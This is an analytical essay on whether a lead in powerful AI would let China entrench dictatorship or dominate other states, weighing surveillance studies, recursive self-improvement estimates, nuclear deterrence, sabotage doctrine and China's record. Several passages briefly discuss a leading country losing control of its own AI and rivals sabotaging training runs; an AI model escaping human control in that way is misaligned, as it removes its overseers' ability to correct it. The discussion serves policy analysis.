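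Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make a dictator's ignorance worse. Dictators already get bad information because subordinates are afraid to report failure. AI learns from data produced by the same system, so it can repeat its errors. If police expect trouble from one ethnic group, they watch it more closely and find more offences, and software trained on their records then flags the group for even closer surveillance. This happens in democracies too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose it. In an autocracy the error may keep growing, and the ruler may trust the results more because they come from a computer.

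Eddie Yang, a political scientist, trained AI to censor Chinese social media posts for *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, varying how much censorship and repression had already shaped the training data. The AI was less accurate when the data had been shaped more, because frightened people had stopped writing the kind of posts it needed to learn to recognise. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to say what they thought. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem.

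Data from places where people could write freely did help. Yang's finding complicates Caplan's argument that free countries undermine dictatorships by their example, because those countries may also supply the uncensored speech that a dictator's censors learn from. A global dictatorship would have no new supply of such speech, although it could keep what it had already collected.

The information problem probably limits narrow tools more than it would powerful AI. People can hide their opinions much more easily than where they go, whom they meet and what they buy. An AI that could follow private conversations would depend less on public posts, and one that reasoned well might allow for its data coming from frightened people. A regime could also keep an uncensored model for its officials, but they would have to dare to believe its output.

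A badly informed dictator may still be powerful. Farrell, Newman and Wallace worried that he would be more dangerous, because he might start a disastrous war. Such a war would make his regime less likely to last indefinitely, but it could also harm neighbouring countries.

### From narrow tools to powerful AI

Facial recognition and cameras roughly halved the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests in China. Suppose they also halved the risk to dictators from popular uprisings and public pressure to democratise, which together account for about a fifth of forced exits in Svolik's data. A regime with a 5 percent yearly risk of collapse would then have a risk of about 4.5 percent, and its half-life would rise from 13.5 years to about 15. This is only an illustration, because preventing a small protest is not the same as preventing a revolution. But on this evidence, today's tools do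 not bring a dictatorship close to permanence.

AI surveillance might do much more against coups, since a few hundred senior officials are easier to watch than a billion people. There is almost no evidence on this, because governments do not publish records of the plots they prevent, and coups are too rare in any one country for a study designed like Beraja and colleagues'. Xu thought surveillance might reduce the danger of a military takeover by making rulers less reliant on soldiers, but left the question to future research.

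Stronger surveillance tools could have much larger effects than the weak ones used so far. High-resolution cameras alone did little against unrest, but adding them to facial recognition roughly doubled its effect, so one technology can become more useful when combined with another. Language models may bring a similar gain by analyzing what cameras and phones collect. Loyal machines that could make arrests would be a greater change, because every system described here still depends on people obeying orders. Studies of existing surveillance cannot show what would happen without that dependence. One sign of such a change would be autocracies that adopt AI cutting the number of armed police and soldiers, as well as the number of people who watch screens.

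The record also shows that a regime does not need to lead in AI to control its own citizens. China's Golden Shield ran partly on networking equipment from the American company Cisco, which Chinese political prisoners later sued over its role. Facial recognition spread through the Chinese police while American laboratories led in most other kinds of AI. Chip controls could still hinder police use of language models, because reading everybody's messages takes a great deal of computing power even with an ordinary model.

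## Whether an AI lead would let one state dictate to the rest

Chinese police did not need the world's best AI to watch Chinese citizens. Dictating to other countries would be much harder, because they have armies, factories, their own AI and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. The Dominance premise is that a lead in powerful AI could overcome all of these.

### What counts as a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a high standard. The United States has had the world's most powerful armed forces since 1945 and has never met it, even during the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons.

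People often describe advantages much smaller than the power to dictate to other states as leads in AI. A company has a commercial lead if it sells more than its rivals, and a benchmark lead if its model scores highest on tests. A country has influence over standards if others build their systems to its specifications. Any of these may make a country more powerful, but none would let it force an unwilling government to obey.

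*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists twelve areas in which a country could lead, including cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and technical education. Different countries could lead in different areas. An American model might solve the hardest mathematics problem while Chinese AI runs in more factories and vehicles.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, was responding to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He agrees that democracies need drones and cyber defences to match China's, but he thinks Amodei skipped the steps between a better model and a military victory. Filling them in would require showing that the advantage works outside tests, that the other side cannot counter it, that the leader can deploy it at scale and that it will outlast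 the next model release.

### From better models to better weapons

Proponents expect AI to take over much of AI research, which would speed up progress and turn the same delay in months into a larger gap in ability. If a rival stayed six months behind while AI research ran ten times faster than today, those six months would contain five years of progress at the present pace. In their account, the leader would then put its AI scientists to work on weapons, build the weapons in automated factories and disable the rival's nuclear forces before the rival caught up.

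Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a gap could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He credited the victory to better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, and put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years.

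He then compared this with a lead of one to three years in superintelligence. For the two leads to be equivalent, AI would have to make military technology advance roughly 7 to 30 times faster than it did before 1991. Aschenbrenner does predict a speed-up of this size, with a century of military progress in less than a decade. The Gulf War shows how much military advantage a 20-year gap gives once it exists, but it isn't evidence for that prediction.

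The coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991 consisted of finished weapons, held by troops who had trained with them for years, whereas a lead in AI is at first a lead in designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Even this lopsided victory did not let the coalition choose Iraq's government. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, until the 2003 invasion, and the United States then spent years fighting insurgents.

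Amodei's June 2026 comparison, of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen, assumes much more. He imagined 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. The weaker country trails by three years and roughly five centuries separate the two armies, so each year of the lead would have to be worth more than 150 years of ordinary progress. Amodei wrote only that the gap "could be" this large, and he gave no calculation to support it.

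### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

The speed-up has begun, though on a much smaller scale. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research and unreleased models and interviewing people there. In November 2026, it estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. It also said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

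The estimate is uncertain, with a range that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as about 1.3 to 3 times. He still reads the findings as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help within a year. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed what METR considered the most useful evidence, supposedly to keep its methods from competitors. The report also came out about two weeks before the company's planned stock-market listing.

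OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of the company's own agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

AI can speed up research without making it speed up indefinitely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. Their condition depends on three numbers:

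- *a* is the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly changes the rate of further improvement.
- *b* is the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in AI's abilities raises that rate.
- *c* is the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises AI's abilities.

Progress accelerates by itself if *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* has been well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more research. AI differs because better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and *b* × *c* measures the strength of that loop.

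Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though they think the figure has been rising. They also warn that the loop could weaken if researchers ran short of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments. A shortage of computing power would probably hurt Chinese developers first, because they have much less of it. AI might also become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work, such as designing missiles.

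At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month delay equals about 11 months of progress at the old pace. For the Gulf War comparison to hold, progress would have to be at least seven times as fast as before, and in deployed weapons. It could reach that speed if the feedback loop kept strengthening, but a government that planned on it today would be relying on a forecast.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that explosive progress is the kind most likely to give one country a huge lead, and also the kind most likely to make that country lose control of its own AI. If that happened, no state would have a decisive advantage, but the result might be worse for everyone. Bauschard similarly criticizes Amodei for warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing.

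### Nuclear deterrence and countermeasures

A country facing conquest by drones could threaten to use nuclear weapons. Amodei worries about submarines and weapons operators, and also suggests that AI might launch a cyberattack on the satellites that detect nuclear launches. Even if all the weapons survived, an attacker might call the defender's bluff, because a drone swarm would be worse than a conventional attack but less terrible than a nuclear one, and a government might hesitate to start a nuclear war over it.

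Disarming a nuclear power is extremely difficult. If an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, its chance of destroying all of them is only about 5 percent. Even at 99.9 percent, it would fail to destroy at least one about a quarter of the time, and a single surviving warhead could destroy a city. The chances would not be independent if one cyberattack could disable the whole command system, which is why Amodei's cyber scenario is more worrying than a hunt for individual submarines. But the attacker would have to risk its own cities on a method that nobody had used in war.

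Amodei thinks nuclear-armed democracies should make their forces harder to attack, but he warns that nobody knows which defences would work against powerful AI. China can take the same precautions. If they work, they limit what any country leading in AI could do, including the United States.

The closest historical test of a monopoly on a decisive weapon is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American programme. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and did not want to start another world war. A proponent can answer that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, can help build better versions of itself. Even so,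 the leader would have to produce its new weapons in quantity and be willing to use them before its rival caught up.

Amodei thinks other countries' drones and cyber defences would protect them only if their AI was about as powerful as the leading country's. He argues that even if attack and defence are evenly balanced in principle, the country with the best AI could still overwhelm the others.

The main dispute is over how close "comparable" has to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one with AI at level 15, but there may be no single step at which the leader can suddenly dominate a rival one level behind. China's AI is now about half a year behind America's. That gap could be one level or fifteen, depending on how fast AI is improving when the confrontation comes.

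### Factories, energy and the spread of technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that countries have overtaken rivals by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, through their whole economies, and that inventing them first mattered less. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding credits this largely to American mechanical engineers, who could use machine tools in many industries.

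Ding and Dafoe applied this history to war in a 2023 paper, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise. They thought it rather unlikely that any country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon.

Powerful AI might spread faster than machine tools did, because a factory could rent expert AI engineers instead of waiting for universities to train people. But the factory would still need machines, metals and electricity. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. But it left physical bottlenecks and the strength of regulation as open questions, and concluded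 that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

China is strong in these areas. Aschenbrenner himself noted in 2024 that China had built about as much new electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into motors and missiles. When it restricted exports of them in 2025, the United States lifted some of its own export restrictions to get supplies moving again, despite having the better AI models.

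An American lead in models would be hard to turn into dominance over China, which makes much of the world's hardware. But a Chinese lead of the same length might be more dangerous to others, because China already has the factories to use it.

### Copying, and whether one country could outgrow the rest

A trailing country can copy the leader's work. Chinese companies already recover part of the American lead through distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that theft is another way to catch up. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five could withstand a determined attack by a major state, people generally put AI companies at two or three. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Even a public announcement can help a competitor. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that performance improved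 as the model used more computing power to answer. Others then found such models much easier to reproduce.

Copying is also the main obstacle to a peaceful route to dominance, in which one country grows until the others no longer matter. The fullest treatment is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative analysis by a group that researches the consequences of advanced AI. It notes that today's economies grow at roughly steady rates, so a country eight times larger than another stays eight times larger if both grow equally fast. Once AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce still more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones.

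In Forethought's simple model, output after time *t* is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant, so an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and everyone else together has 40 percent. The larger bloc's share rises to about 86 percent by the time it has grown tenfold and about 98 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

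In the model, the two sides do not trade. A country with less than half of world output could not outgrow the rest, because the others could form a larger economy by trading with one another. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Forethought estimates that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring it to about 70 percent, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a bloc that expected to double its output every year might accept a temporary loss.

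The harder problem is that American companies would want to sell their AI abroad. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build advanced robots. Germany would then have the robots and the ability to make more. To prevent this, the American government would have to block such sales, at great cost to the companies. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also make this effort.

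A bloc could make its lead permanent by moving into space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. But Forethought's analysis leaves out military intervention, which the countries falling behind would have strong reason to consider while they still could.

In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one reader disputed the point about copying. The reader argued that once AI systems do all the research, no human employees will know the secrets and no human spies can join the team. In the reader's view, even a small country could then outgrow the world with a head start of some years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. This is a good reason not to assume that secrets will always leak as quickly as they do now. It matters less for exported products such as robots, because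 buyers can take them apart.

### Sabotaging the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that superintelligence could give one state an overwhelming advantage, but they think other powers would sabotage a project that seemed about to produce it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

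If they are right, the Dominance premise fails for a political reason. A lead could be decisive in principle, but the other powers would never let anyone secure one. Aschenbrenner also expected states to have strong incentives to disable a rival's superintelligence clusters, though he hoped a commanding American lead would persuade China to accept a deal instead.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this kind of deterrence requires red lines that every side understands and can monitor, such as training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. The states enforcing them must be able and willing to corrupt a training run. Security at AI projects would also have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. American laboratories would no longer meet that last condition if they locked down as tightly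 as Aschenbrenner wants.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that MAIM could hold for long. They argue that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without enormous data centres, so there will be fewer obvious targets. AI may also become so good at repairing software that covert sabotage stops working, leaving missiles as the main threat. And the threat will deter a government only if it already believes that its rivals take superintelligence seriously enough to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the situation stable. They may be right about the motive, but the threat protects best against a lead that rivals can see coming, and much less against a secret breakthrough.

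### Whether the leader writes the rules

The milder claim from Anthropic, that leading democracies can shape the rules and norms for AI, does not depend on conquest.

The internet is a precedent for a technological lead giving one state power over the rest. American researchers designed its basic protocols with government money, and the rest of the world adopted them. The US Commerce Department kept formal oversight of the internet's address system until 2016, although China and other governments wanted a larger role for the United Nations.

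European data protection law is a precedent against the idea that an AI lead would let one state dictate to the rest, because it shows that governments with large markets can regulate technology built elsewhere. The European Union had no internet companies to rival Google or Facebook when its General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Google and Facebook still had to follow the regulation if they wanted European customers, and countries such as Brazil passed similar laws.

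Leading the early internet did not give the United States control over how other governments used it. China uses the same internet protocols as other countries but still blocks foreign websites and censors its citizens. A leader in AI might likewise set technical standards that do nothing to prevent authoritarian lock-in.

Amodei's proposed coalition would have leverage over other states, beyond setting a good example, because its members would control the supply of advanced chips. A coalition could have that leverage without the best model, but only temporarily. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that denying China chips could slow it by a few years at most, because after that China would build its own.

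## What China's record says about its use of superintelligent AI

A lead in powerful AI would be less dangerous if the state that held it did not want to dominate others. The Disposition premise is that China's leaders want to dominate others, or would come to want this once they had the means. Proponents infer this from the CCP's record. They argue that because the Party represses people in China with the tools it has, it would use far stronger tools to repress them totally and extend its rule abroad.

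The inference that China would use superintelligent AI to increase repression at home and to rule foreigners combines two claims that need different evidence. The claim about repression at home assumes that weak tools limit repression today more than the leaders' own choices do. The claim about ruling foreigners assumes that the motives behind repression at home would also drive a government to rule other countries' people. Someone who gives the first claim a 90 percent chance and the second 20 percent can give the two together at most 20 percent. A permanent dictatorship inside China would require only the first.

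Aschenbrenner admitted in Situational Awareness that he did not know the CCP's intentions. He also wrote that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. That argument doesn't depend on China's record, and it would apply to an American president too.

### Repression inside China

Besides the internment of Uyghurs, Aschenbrenner's evidence about China's conduct at home includes the suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance, censorship and the constitutional change that let Xi Jinping stay in office for life. Officials in Xinjiang repressed far more people than those with any link to violence. They enforced birth limits so harshly that the region's official birth rate roughly halved between 2017 and 2019. Beijing promised Britain in 1984 that Hong Kong would keep its own system for fifty years after the 1997 handover. It imposed a national security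 law in 2020, less than halfway through that period, and the city's courts have since jailed many leading opposition politicians.

China's leaders have also said publicly that they want AI for social control. The State Council, China's cabinet, predicted in its 2017 AI plan that AI would track changes in public psychology and play "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". In August 2025 it listed public order among the areas where it wanted officials to use more AI.

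Many political scientists, however, think governments repress mainly in response to threats. Christian Davenport found the pattern so regular that he called it the "law of coercive responsiveness". Rioting in Xinjiang's capital killed nearly 200 people in 2009. In 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, and the government blamed Xinjiang separatists. Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici argued in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020) that the leadership turned to mass detention partly because it feared Uyghur links with militant groups abroad. Hong Kong's security law followed months of enormous protests. If fear drives repression, a ruler whom AI had made safe might repress less.

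The years after these crackdowns give little support to that hope. Hong Kong's government passed another security law in 2024, long after the protests had ended. Xu's finding that counties with the Golden Shield later spent more on security also counts against it.

The Party regards some political ideas as threats. In 2013 its leaders circulated an internal paper, known as Document No. 9, that warned officials against constitutional democracy, an independent press and civil society. Its leaders cannot feel safe while people hold these ideas, and AI that could read private conversations would find many more people who do.

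Still, better tools have not always brought more repression. Mao's government killed and imprisoned far more people with paper files and loudspeakers than Deng Xiaoping's did with telephones and computers. Most of the difference came from what the leaders wanted. A future leader with excellent surveillance might still ease controls, but another Mao would be far more dangerous with AI than the first was without it.

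In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to let a president serve more than two terms. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the presidency is largely ceremonial. Xi's real power comes from leading the Party and its military commission, and neither post had a formal term limit. The vote mostly showed that nobody in the leadership could stop him. That makes an orderly succession less likely, but it doesn't prove that he plans to control people's private lives.

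On this evidence, China's present leaders would almost certainly use powerful AI to make the Party's monopoly on politics more secure. It is less clear that they would seek total control of everyone's life. Most Chinese people can now choose their work, travel and spend their money much as they like, and the Party benefits from the resulting prosperity. It might prefer a system that leaves people alone until they organise, which would still be a dictatorship and could still be permanent.

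### Taiwan, exiles and world order

Taiwan is the best evidence for the claim about China's conduct abroad. The CCP has never governed the island, whose 23 million people elect their own leaders. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" to prevent Taiwan's formal independence. In 2022 a new Chinese government policy paper dropped an earlier promise to send no troops or officials to the island after unification. That year China's ambassador to France said the Taiwanese would need re-education after unification, which is probably one source of Aschenbrenner's remark that the regime wants to "reeducate" a free neighbour.

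A Chinese conquest of Taiwan would end a democracy and could start a war with the United States. But Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory separated by a civil war, and it makes no such claim to Japan's main islands, Australia or France. An invasion would show that China's leaders would use force to take land they consider theirs. It would be much weaker evidence that they want to govern everyone else.

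China also pursues its critics abroad. Aschenbrenner mentions police in China summoning the families of students who protested overseas. Freedom House counted more than 1,200 incidents of physical repression against exiles between 2014 and 2024, such as assaults, abductions and forced returns. It attributes about a fifth of them to China, more than to any other government. In 2023 Hong Kong's police offered rewards of HK$1 million for help in arresting activists who had moved abroad.

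These operations violate other countries' sovereignty, but they mostly extend China's domestic repression abroad, since most of the targets are people whose criticism could reach an audience in China. Economic pressure on foreign governments is closer to what proponents of a democratic lead fear. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid in 2020, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian wine and barley. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, China blocked much of Lithuania's trade. A more powerful China would probably use such pressure more often, and many governments might learn not to criticise it. The world would then be less free, but it would not be under a world dictatorship.

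Scholars who read the Party's own texts disagree about its larger aims. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that the Party has a long-standing strategy to displace American leadership, first in Asia and then worldwide. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan examined about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concluded that China's aims are limited, stable and mostly about keeping the regime secure at home. Xi said in 2017 that China would not export its model. Aschenbrenner treats one side of this dispute as settled when he writes that the regime "explicitly seeks a China-centric world order."

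In its official statements, Beijing promotes an international order that stresses national sovereignty, meaning that no outsider should tell a government how to treat its citizens. Such an order would suit dictators everywhere by reducing the pressure on them to reform, but it would not turn any free country into a dictatorship. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studied how great powers spread new technologies, called it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. He compared the idea to the earlier American belief that the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran. He also quoted the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubted that Chinese-style infrastructure would make governments more repressive unless they had already embraced authoritarianism.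 Chinese surveillance exports mostly fit this view, since the customers that bought more in years of unrest were autocracies and weak democracies.

China did all of this while facing stronger opponents. It has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but American power may explain some of this restraint, and the premise concerns what China would do without American power to restrain it. The South China Sea offers a partial test, because China's neighbours there are weak and its navy has grown quickly. Xi said at the White House in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, but China later installed missiles there. In 2016 it also rejected a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the sea. In this case, China's ambitions or its willingness to act on them grew with its power.

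Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found in 2005 that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually accepting less than half of the land in question. He argued that it compromised mainly when unrest at home made its leaders want good relations with their neighbours. If he is right, a government that no longer feared unrest because of AI would lose one of its main reasons to compromise, so it might not become gentler abroad even if it did at home.

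### Regime type and war

Critics of Amodei argue that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own citizens, and that we should judge whether a country threatens others by how aggressive it is. Amodei himself wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI-enabled repression.

Research on the "democratic peace" seems most helpful to proponents of a democratic lead. Established democracies have almost never fought wars against each other, which Jack Levy called in 1988 the nearest thing to an empirical law in international relations. Sceptics such as Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa reply that democracies were rare before 1945 and that many were allies against the Soviet Union afterwards, so common enemies may explain the peace better than elections do.

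The democratic peace, if it is real, holds only between democracies. Most studies find that democracies are about as likely as other states to go to war overall, because they often fight autocracies, as the United States and Britain did when they invaded Iraq in 2003. A world of democracies might therefore be peaceful, but the research does not show that an autocracy with a lead in AI would attack while a democracy with the same lead would hold back.

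Democracies have also interfered a great deal in other countries' politics. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted about 70 American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, more than 60 of them secret. Dov Levin found that the United States intervened in 81 foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, and the Soviet Union or Russia in 36. Some of the American operations helped dictators, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. This record weakens any inference about a country's conduct abroad from its political system alone.

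Differences among autocracies give proponents of a democratic lead a stronger argument. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of regime start military disputes. Autocracies in which civilian elites could punish a leader for a failed war were about as cautious as democracies. Regimes run by one unchecked leader or by military officers were more likely to start conflicts. China under Hu Jintao resembled the more cautious autocracies, but Xi has moved it towards one-man rule. The end of term limits may therefore be stronger evidence of danger abroad than of repression at home.

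AI could push China further in that direction, because machines that protected a ruler from his colleagues would also keep those colleagues from restraining him abroad. The Permanence premise would then add support to the foreign half of the inference. This reasoning applies to any autocrat with such machines. Weeks's evidence also includes many small clashes and border disputes, and no regime in it could have ruled the world.

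### Whether China's leaders want superintelligence

Aschenbrenner expected a huge Chinese effort "if and when" the CCP woke up to AGI. More than two years later, specialists who follow Chinese policy see few signs of such an effort.

The main official programme is AI Plus, the August 2025 policy that also covers public order. The State Council wanted more than 70 percent of the economy and society to be using new AI devices and software agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Officials hope it will raise growth and help with an ageing population. China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI only as something whose development paths the country will "explore". The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial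 intelligence", which is less dramatic than the English term.

Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the publication that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and uses in the physical world. These choices partly reflect a shortage of chips and money, so they might change if the shortage ended.

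*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He and Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. In their view, the real race to AGI is between American companies.

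Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also pointed to China's work on safety. In February 2025, with government support, Chinese experts launched an association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced a global AI governance plan that called for international cooperation and common technical standards. He also proposed an international organisation for AI. But the plan doesn't commit China to stop using AI against dissidents, and a government could sincerely want to prevent AI accidents and still want to use AI for repression.

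The sceptics' publications are not all independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China article and the research behind much of the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him. Sheehan, Chan and others provide some separate support for his position. Rendall and colleagues are also more cautious than he is, writing that China does not obviously talk or behave, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

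There are some signs in the other direction. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said that they are pursuing AGI, though with much less money than their American rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan in AI investment and a Reuters report that China had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Both would also make sense if the government simply considered AI an important industry.

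The commentator Hanania asked in September 2026 why China wasn't already trying to slow AI research, given how readily it suppresses smaller harms, such as the smoking and cleavage blurred out of the Chinese version of a video game trailer. If China's leaders expected superintelligence soon, they would have strong reasons either to restrict it or to race for it, but they have not visibly done either. The simplest explanation is that they don't expect it soon.

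If so, their documents are weak evidence about how they would use it, because people seldom plan for something they do not expect. They might not need to plan for it either, since the government could take control of a very powerful system after a Chinese company built it. Anthropic argued in its *2028* paper that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the CCP would have been the first to have a tool for breaking into American infrastructure. Ding granted that there is "some validity" to this, since Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a company to share what such a model found, but he thought it unclear whether the rules covered AI companies.

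### Beijing's replies to Anthropic

Two weeks after Anthropic released its *2028* paper, the state-run Science and Technology Daily published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. Liang and Hu (2026) complained that the company had advised Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue.

Amodei's September essay provoked a stronger response. He had called for the industry to slow down and for cooperation with China, but he had also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, as Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back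 at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". (Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, attributed that phrase to Xi himself, but it comes from the newspaper's editorial.)

Officials made similar accusations in policy statements. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that a top security official, in an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to manage the security risks of AI. Xi has proposed a governance framework among developing countries and presented China as a leader in open-source AI.

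These replies are weak evidence of what China would do with a lead, because Beijing would deny a plan to dominate others if it had one and would resent being cut off from chips even if it didn't. They show that Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to keep it weak. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts its access to computing power. American pressure could also change Chinese intentions, so later hostility from Beijing would not prove that the original suspicion was right.

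### Evidence that would change the estimate

Chinese leaders would make general statements about peace or national greatness whether or not the premise is true, so those statements are not a useful test of it. The signs in the table would be more informative.

| Claim about China's leaders | Signs that would support it | Signs that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| They would use powerful AI for total repression at home | Police use language models to read most private messages. Officials tighten control over private life without any unrest to prompt it. | Detentions and censorship fall once unrest has ended. A new leader accepts legal limits on his own power. |
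| They would use it to dominate other countries | China uses force where it has no territorial claim, or demands that foreign countries change their system of government. | China settles disputes with much weaker neighbours by compromise. It accepts inspections of its military AI. |
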